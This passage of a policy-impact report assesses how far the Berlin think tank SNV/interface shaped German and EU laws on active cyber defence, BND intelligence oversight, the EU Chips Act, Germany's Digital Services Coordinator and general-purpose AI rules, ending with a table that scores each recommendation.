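The EU Cybersecurity Act sets the tasks of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. interface published a paper on revising the Act in March 2025, and the Commission proposed a revision in January 2026. The proposal would give ENISA more tasks and add EU-wide rules on risky suppliers, the subject Kleinhans had worked on in Germany. On 1 July 2026, eco's *Infopapier zur aktuellen Cybersicherheitspolitik* (2026) still listed the revision among the changes under way. interface's paper reached the Bundestag early enough to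 have influenced the proposal, but the Commission wrote the proposal, and no public evidence links it to the paper.

### Active cyber defence

The 2021 coalition agreement rejected hackbacks "in principle". In January 2023 Herpig told the Digital Affairs Committee that, after years of debate, nobody outside the government could tell which powers the authorities lacked. SNV asked the Interior Ministry to publish a concept with practical examples.

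The next government, a coalition of the CDU/CSU and the SPD, decided to go ahead. Its cabinet agreed on key points in August 2025, and the Interior Ministry published a draft on 27 February 2026. The draft would let the BKA redirect or block data traffic, enter computers to collect, change or delete data, and forbid people to operate dangerous systems. The BKA could do all this without the owner's knowledge, although private systems had extra judicial protection. The Federal Police would also gain powers, and the BSI could search systems for intruders before anyone had reported an attack.

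The federal government mainly argued that its agencies could investigate attacks but often could not stop them. In the bill it sent to the Bundesrat, it wrote that the police and the BSI needed ways to halt attacks before they caused serious damage (Bundesregierung, 2026). heise online's *Permission for Hackback* explains that the BKA could, for example, disable the servers that criminals use to control thousands of hijacked devices. In a speech, Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt (2026) described the bill as a switch from reconnaissance to defence. The detectives' union BDK (2026) welcomed the powers.

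Herpig accepted that active cyber defence can improve security if the state chooses its operations carefully, but warned that an attack can look as if it came from somewhere else. The police might then disable a computer that belongs to another victim, possibly abroad. Herpig wanted the state to use the mildest measure that works, publish figures on how often it uses these powers, and regulate where the police get their hacking tools.

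Herpig also objected to the ministry's staffing plans, which he thought had the priorities reversed. The ministry planned around 300 posts for active cyber defence by 2030, more than 250 at the BKA and the rest at the Federal Police. The BSI's new posts would cover only three searches for intruders a year. Herpig cited the Federal Audit Office, which in 2025 had found the government's own IT systems still deficient and recommended ordinary security measures.

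The more fundamental objection was legal, because averting danger is mainly a task for Germany's states. Politicians had discussed for years whether giving the BKA such powers would require a change to the constitution, but after the 2025 election the government lacked the two-thirds majority to change it. In Herpig's view, the government avoided the problem by spreading powers over several federal agencies, which made the fragmentation worse. Others outside interface shared the constitutional doubt. The Bundestag's research service (2026) cites a 2020 law article on the need for constitutional reform in this field.

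Bitkom shared several of the objections. It warned that counter-attacks could hit uninvolved people. Its lobby register entry, *Maßvolle Einführung von aktiver Cyberabwehr* (2026), called for approval by judges and no hackbacks at all, a stricter position on hackbacks than the think tank's.

The bill passed anyway. The cabinet adopted it on 27 May 2026 (Bitkom, 2026), and the Bundestag passed it on 12 November with the votes of the CDU/CSU and the SPD (*Bundestag beschließt Cybersicherheitsgesetz*, 2026). The Bundesrat has also approved it, according to the news agency report *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026). *Bundestag beschließt Cybersicherheitsgesetz mit 375 Stellen* (Seyfferth, 2026) puts the planned federal posts at 375. That figure may include agencies that the earlier 300 left out, so it does not show that the police share grew, but it does not suggest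 that the government cut back either.

interface may have gained something on procedure. In 2021 Herpig had asked for reasonable deadlines for comments, after the ministry had given outsiders 26 hours. This time the ministry's letter to another police union was dated 25 February, according to DPolG's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), and interface commented on 17 March. Almost three weeks is a clear improvement, though many others had complained about the old deadlines, and this is only one bill.

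### Control of the BND

The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, intercepts large amounts of foreign communications. In 2016, three years after Edward Snowden's disclosures and during a parliamentary inquiry, the government proposed a law to give the interception of the communications of foreigners abroad a firmer legal basis. Germany already had the G10 Commission, which approves surveillance that affects people protected by the constitution's guarantee of private communications. The government wanted a separate panel of two judges and a federal prosecutor for surveillance of foreigners abroad.

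Wetzling argued for strengthening the G10 Commission instead of dividing control among still more bodies, and testified on the bill that September. The Bundestag set up the separate panel anyway. In March 2019 Wetzling and Kilian Vieth followed up with an international comparison of good surveillance laws and oversight methods. Herpig recommended the comparison to the Interior Committee the next month.

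Reporters Without Borders and several foreign journalists challenged the 2016 law before the Federal Constitutional Court, with support from the Society for Civil Rights, a German group that brings strategic lawsuits. On 19 May 2020 the court ruled that the constitution's protection of private communications also binds the BND when it monitors foreigners abroad. It found the law unconstitutional and gave the Bundestag until the end of 2021 to replace it. The judges also said they expected an independent, court-like body to approve surveillance and a second independent body to be able to check the BND's work on its own initiative.

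The 2021 law followed that description closely. It replaced the 2016 panel with the Independent Control Council (Unabhängiger Kontrollrat), which has one branch of experienced federal judges and another for administrative checks. Oversight is stronger than before but still divided, because the G10 Commission kept its own responsibilities.

The court's demands explain most of this. Wetzling called for stronger control in 2016, but the Bundestag largely ignored the advice until the court forced it to act four years later. The government then adopted largely what the judges had demanded, but did not merge the oversight bodies, which the ruling had not required. If SNV's arguments had driven the reform, at least some of its more distinctive ideas would probably have survived too.

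SNV may still have influenced the law in smaller ways. Wetzling and Vieth commented on the draft in 2020 and may have improved details. SNV's years of papers on oversight may also have helped officials understand what the court required. SNV might have influenced the judges too, but showing that would take evidence such as a citation in the judgment. The journalists who sued have a much stronger claim to have changed the law.

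The next reform is a new BND law, which the government was drafting in March 2026. It would let the service take part in active cyber defence. interface wants clear limits on automated data analysis. There is no sign yet of a finished law.

interface's study of June 2026 deals with a related gap. Apps and advertising companies collect people's locations and habits, and brokers sell the data, so an intelligence service can sometimes buy information that it would otherwise need permission to intercept. The BND Act has rules on intercepting foreign communications and on breaking into foreigners' computers abroad, both of which Herpig cited in 2023 as existing powers for cyber defence. Buying data is neither. interface's paper on the subject reached the government in May, while the BND reform was in preparation. If the new law regulates such purchases, this will be a better test of influence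 than the 2021 reform, because no German court has yet forced the government to act on them.

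## Chip, platform and AI recommendations compared with the laws

SNV's main advice to the EU on chips was not to pay for a leading-edge factory, but the EU and Germany then spent several years trying to get one.

### The argument against a leading-edge factory

In March 2021 the European Commission set a goal for Europe to make at least 20% of the world's chips by value by 2030, including the most advanced ones. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres (nm). The numbers are now marketing terms, but a lower one still means a newer process that fits more transistors on a chip. The Commission wanted 2nm, which no company had yet reached. A month later Kleinhans (2021) called the plan futile in *The lack of semiconductor manufacturing in Europe*, a paper the German Foreign Office had helped to fund.

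Kleinhans mainly argued that the factory would lack customers. A 5nm factory cost nearly $20 billion to build and over $1 billion a year to run, and it had to run almost full to recover that money within a few years. Only TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea had kept up with the newest processes. Europe's chip companies mostly supplied carmakers and industrial firms, which rarely need those processes, so they would order little. Kleinhans cited a forecast that all smaller buyers combined, including Europeans, would account for 6% of the world's 7nm capacity and 8% of its 5nm capacity in 2021.

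The factory would therefore have depended on American designers such as Apple and Nvidia. But TSMC and Samsung were planning factories in the United States, and a chip designed for one company's process cannot easily be made with another's. If a European consortium developed its own process, customers would have to design chips that no other factory could make.

Kleinhans also rejected the car industry's chip shortage as a reason to build chip factories. Carmakers had cut their orders in 2020, and when they wanted chips again, electronics firms had already booked the factories' capacity. Most car chips also use older manufacturing processes.

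Kleinhans wanted the EU to spend on chip design first. Companies that design chips but leave the manufacturing to others accounted for a third of the world's chip sales in 2020, and Europe's share of that business had fallen from 4% to 2% in ten years. If the EU wanted factories immediately, he thought they should use processes of 14nm and above, which European industry needed. He repeated part of this in a May 2022 statement for the Dutch parliament's *Roundtable discussion "European Chips Act"*, urging the EU to invest in much more than a "cutting-edge mega-fab".

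In *The Missing Strategy in Europe's Chip Ambitions*, Kleinhans (2024) argued that Europe could reach the 20% target and still import most types of chips, because a factory for memory chips cannot make the power chips that an electric car needs. Europe's factories would also still need chemicals and equipment from Japan and the United States, and would still send finished wafers to Asia for packaging. Kleinhans did not oppose all factory subsidies, but he wanted governments to study their own chip industries, hire people who understand them and use that knowledge in dealing with the United States. He also recommended Japan's approach of protecting the companies that other countries cannot do without. Europe has several, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip manufacturing equipment.

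### The Chips Act and Magdeburg

The EU Chips Act came into force in September 2023. It kept the 20% target and made it easier for governments to subsidise factories. It also set up an online platform with design tools for small companies and a fund for start-ups, and provided for mapping the supply chain. The EU adopted some of what SNV wanted on design, but at the same time as factory subsidies rather than before them.

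SNV deserves little credit for the Act's chip design measures. As Kleinhans pointed out in 2021, the Commission had already promised to strengthen chip design in 2013 and 2018. According to a speaker biography, his work "informed" the Act, but his own account suggests that outside advice had little influence. He writes that one Commission department drafted most of the text in a hurry, with unusually little input from the others, and that the text hardly changed before it became law.

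Germany took the largest risk, with the federal government promising a subsidy of about €10 billion for two Intel factories in Magdeburg. Intel announced the factories in March 2022, with an investment of €30 billion and 3,000 jobs, according to the business site MyBusinessFuture. It halted the project in September 2024, less than a month after Chancellor Olaf Scholz broke ground for a TSMC factory near Dresden, according to Fortune's *German dream of becoming a global chip superpower is fading fast* (2025). Intel cancelled the project in July 2025.

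The EU and Germany rejected SNV's main advice, but events mostly proved it right.

The 20% target is out of reach. In 2024 the Commission forecast a share of only 11.7% by 2030. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?* describes this figure as a share of manufacturing capacity, but according to Kleinhans the Commission measured revenue across the whole supply chain, from chemicals to packaging. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded in April 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to reach 20%.

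Intel's unbuilt plant in Magdeburg is less conclusive evidence for Kleinhans's argument. Intel admitted that it had built capacity ahead of demand, which is close to what Kleinhans had warned about. But the company was also in financial trouble for reasons that had little to do with Europe, and it might have built the plant otherwise. Intel also designs many of its own chips, so it depended less on European customers than the factory Kleinhans had in mind would have.

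Kleinhans also made at least one poor forecast. In 2021 he thought Intel was more likely to open its Irish factories to other companies than TSMC was to build a new factory in the EU. TSMC is now building one in Dresden, which will make older generations of chips for cars and industry, roughly the kind he recommended. Bosch, Infineon and NXP each own a tenth of it, and their need for such chips explains the project better than SNV's paper does.

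Supporters of subsidies cite Europe's dependence on foreign factories. The *Chips Act Report* (2025) from SEMI, the industry's trade association, points to two decades of decline in Europe's share of manufacturing and credits the Act with mobilising significant resources. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *The Fab is Not Enough* (2026) goes further and proposes a European facility of €80–120 billion, with a leading-edge 2nm-class complex by 2035. It proposes defence ministries as the main customers for secure, long-lasting chips, which partly answers Kleinhans's question about who would buy them. But armed forces need such chips in small numbers, and their orders would hardly fill a 2nm factory's capacity.

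The better objection to Kleinhans is that he assumed the United States would always sell chips to Europe. In 2021 he argued that if relying on Taiwan and South Korea was too risky, Europe could probably buy from the United States. According to *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability*, by the think tank CFG, deliberate political restrictions are now the main threat to Europe's chip supply. Yet CFG wants the EU to map its dependencies and stay indispensable to others, much as Kleinhans did in 2024. It does not conclude that Europe should build more factories.

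The EU is now revising the Chips Act. Kleinhans warned in 2024 that a second version would probably change little in practice, because national governments still had to do their own work. If the revision replaces the 20% target with goals such as indispensability, it will match SNV's recommendations more closely than the 2023 law did, but SNV will share the credit with CFG and others.

### Germany's platform regulator

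The DSA requires every member state to name a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator takes complaints from users, supervises smaller platforms, vets researchers who want data from large ones and represents the country on an EU board. In 2022 Jaursch proposed a specialised, independent authority for this role. interface's *Why Germany needs strong platform oversight structures* (2022) argues that such a body could concentrate on subjects like recommendation algorithms because it would have no older duties.

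The government instead chose the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates electricity, gas, telecoms, post and railways. Jaursch (2023), in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums für Digitales und Verkehr vom 01.08.2023*, called this a passable short-term solution but still wanted a separate authority in the long run. The coordinator would take no instructions on its decisions, but it would share the agency's personnel and IT departments, and the agency's president would choose its head. The law took effect on 14 May 2024 with the coordinator inside the agency (Bundesnetzagentur, 2024).

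SNV did not get its way on the main question but did much better on the details. Jaursch had advised against giving the Federal Office of Justice responsibility for social networks, and the cabinet's bill gave it none. He had asked that users be able to take any complaint to the coordinator by default, and the bill allowed this. But it dropped some passages he liked, including the qualifications required of the coordinator's head.

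Jaursch (2024), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines deutschen Digitale-Dienste-Gesetzes vom 22. Dezember 2023*, asked the Bundestag to restore the expertise requirements for the head of Germany's Digital Services Coordinator. Its digital committee did so five weeks later. The amendments in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2024) require the head to know the business models of digital services and the law that applies to them. As Jaursch had also asked, they give the coordinator Germany's vote on the EU board, require a user-friendly complaints system and make the advisory council publish its papers. He had wanted to bar all the coordinator's staff from running companies, but the committee barred only the head, and only from running digital companies.

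No other law in SNV's record matches its advice on so many details in so short a time. Still, these matches are hard to attribute to SNV. On 5 February, a week before SNV published its comment, the committee had sent its witnesses a list of questions, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Fragenkatalog* (2024). According to vzbv's *Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz* (2024), a statement by the federation of consumer organisations, the first question was about the head's qualifications, the council and staffing. The committee was therefore already considering these points. The rule on qualifications came from the ministry's own earlier draft, and the Bundesrat had also suggested publishing the council's papers, as Jaursch acknowledged.

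SNV did not testify either. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2024) includes the consumer federation, the Society for Civil Rights and AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions. Civil society groups had been calling for a strong coordinator since early 2023. But Jaursch had sent the ministry detailed comments in August 2023, long before the committee wrote its questions, and those comments may have helped put the points on the committee's agenda. SNV probably contributed to these changes as one of several groups that wanted them.

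### The coordinator in practice

Staffing is the clearest failure. The ministry draft planned about 62 specialist posts, which Jaursch considered a minimum. On 1 January 2026 the agency had the equivalent of 34.18 full-time staff for supervision under both the DSA and the AI Act, according to the government's answer in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (2026). The industry association eco warned of massive understaffing in *New Tasks for the Digital Services Coordinator* (2025), when the government planned to add political advertising to the coordinator's duties.

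The law kept the research budget that Jaursch had defended, and the committee added that the coordinator could use it to work with research institutions. In 2024 the coordinator spent €110,000 on studies, a modest amount for an authority expected to understand how platforms work.

The advisory council exists, but politicians choose its members. Jaursch had feared party-political appointments and wanted the coordinator to have a say. Under the law, the Bundestag nominates the members and the Economics Ministry appoints them in consultation with the digital ministry, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Newly composed Advisory Council of the Digital Services Coordinator elects new Chair* (2026). In July 2024, the governing parties chose members including Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, both witnesses at the hearing, according to the SPD-Fraktion's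 *Mitglieder des Beirates bei der Koordinierungsstelle für digitale Dienste nach dem Digitalen-Dienste-Gesetz* (2024). Jaursch's proposal to pay members an allowance so that small organisations could afford to take part also failed.

The coordinator had no permanent head for more than a year. The Bundesnetzagentur (2025) then named Johannes Heidelberger, who had worked at the agency since 2012. Jaursch had suggested that the Bundestag could propose candidates.

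So far, the coordinator has not become the mail room he warned of, which would forward cases without handling them because too many authorities shared the work. The law does give some duties to the state media authorities, a federal youth protection office and the data protection commissioner. Yet of 2,033 DSA complaints in 2025, the coordinator forwarded only three to other German authorities, according to the Digital Services Coordinator's *Activity report 2025* (2026). It sent 255 to other EU countries, including 237 to Ireland, where several of the largest platforms have their European headquarters.

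Jaursch also wanted the coordinator to be evaluated regularly. The cabinet's bill added a review after five years, but mainly of how the authorities work together. In February 2026 the government said it did not plan to evaluate the coordinator's work because it does not supervise the coordinator. Without such a review, a separate authority is unlikely to be reconsidered in the form SNV proposed. Bitkom (2025) has proposed regrouping digital supervision under the new digital ministry. That might produce a more specialised authority, but it would be closer to the government than Jaursch wanted.

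On the newer subject of age limits for social media, interface published an overview of national laws alongside its tracker in May 2026. This work is too recent to link to a policy decision.

### General-purpose AI

In the lobby register, interface declared that it wanted European AI legislation with binding rules and effective state oversight for general-purpose AI (models that people can use for many tasks). The Lobbyregister's *EU-Gesetz zur künstlichen Intelligenz* (2025) lists this aim as active from 30 June 2025 to 14 April 2026. The AI Act had been in force since August 2024, so the entry documents at most an effort to influence how the EU applied or amended the Act, and is not evidence that interface shaped the original text.

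The Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. For the most capable models, companies must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Companies may decline to sign it, but the Act's duties still apply to them.

In July 2023, before the AI Act was final, SNV researchers Pegah Maham and Sabrina Küspert published a map of the risks of general-purpose AI, grouped under unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. In the final Act, "systemic risk" covers large-scale dangers from the most capable models, including misuse, whereas SNV used the term for effects on society such as the concentration of economic power. The European Parliament had already voted for duties on such models in June 2023. SNV may have helped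 officials think about the risks, but it did not originate the demand for rules.

It is harder to judge whether oversight is effective, because the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been able to fine their providers only since August 2026. The changes to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, and left the core duties for general-purpose models in place.

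The German enforcement law matters less here because the AI Office, not the member states, supervises these models. The law was still in the legislative process in February 2026. It would make the Federal Network Agency the main supervisor for other AI rules. The ministry draft also provides for an evaluation of the new supervisory structures, as Jaursch had wanted for platforms.

### Computing clusters, start-ups and AI literacy

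interface's AI proposals of 2026 are more specific, so it will be easier to tell whether governments adopt them. The most detailed is about large AI computing clusters, which interface wants the law to treat separately from ordinary data centres. According to the June 2026 entry in the Lobbyregister, operators would have to meet minimum standards of energy efficiency and reduce their consumption when the power grid is under strain. They would disclose how fully they use their machines and how much computing they get from each megawatt-hour. Authorities would check a cluster's effect on the grid before approving it, and minimum targets for its use would follow in stages.

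Some of these demands are in tension. A cluster that must keep its machines busy has less freedom to switch them off when electricity is scarce. Lawmakers could measure use over a whole year and still require short interruptions, but they would have to write the rules carefully. The paper went to the government on 5 May, the day interface published its study *From Chips to Grids*.

A month earlier, interface had proposed measures on AI summaries in search engines. These summaries answer questions directly and may keep readers away from the news sites that supplied the information. It wants authorities to use competition law first. In the longer term, it wants more public money for independent journalism and labels that show the quality of an AI answer's sources.

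In July interface published a policy brief on how public computing centres can serve start-ups that apply AI, using Poland as its example. In August it published a framework for AI literacy at work. The AI Act has required companies that provide or use AI systems to train their staff since February 2025, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed that governments and the Commission should encourage training instead. Companies seem to want guidance. Between July 2025 and January 2026, 11 of the 55 enquiries that companies and public bodies sent to the Federal Network Agency's AI help desk were about AI literacy, more than on any other subject except general questions about the Act.

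The table uses the same labels as the one for cybersecurity and intelligence.

| Recommendation | Made in | What followed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leading-edge chip factory | 2021 | German subsidy for Intel, which cancelled the plant in 2025 | Not adopted |
| Chip design before factories | 2021 | The Chips Act funded both | Partly adopted |
| Any new factories at 14nm and above | 2021 | Subsidies for TSMC in Dresden, but also for Intel | Partly adopted |
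| No chip policy based on the 20% target | 2024 | Revision of the Chips Act under way | Undecided |
| A separate authority for platforms | 2022 | Coordinator inside the Federal Network Agency | Not adopted |
| Qualified head and sole vote on the EU board | 2023 | The German law of 2024 | Adopted |
| Public papers from the advisory council | 2024 | The German law of 2024 | Adopted |
| A say for the coordinator in choosing the council | 2024 | Parliament and ministries choose | Not adopted |
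| A research budget for the coordinator | 2023 | Kept in the law of 2024 | Adopted |
| At least 62 specialist posts | 2023 | About 34 in January 2026 | Not adopted |
| An evaluation of the coordinator | 2023 | A review of cooperation between authorities | Partly adopted |
| Binding rules for general-purpose AI | 2025 | Already in the AI Act of 2024 | Adopted |
| Effective oversight of general-purpose AI | 2025 | Fines possible since August 2026 | Undecided |
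| Separate rules for AI computing clusters | 2026 | No law yet | Undecided |
| Measures on AI search summaries | 2026 | No law yet | Undecided |
| Public computing for start-ups; AI literacy | 2026 | Too recent to judge | Undecided |
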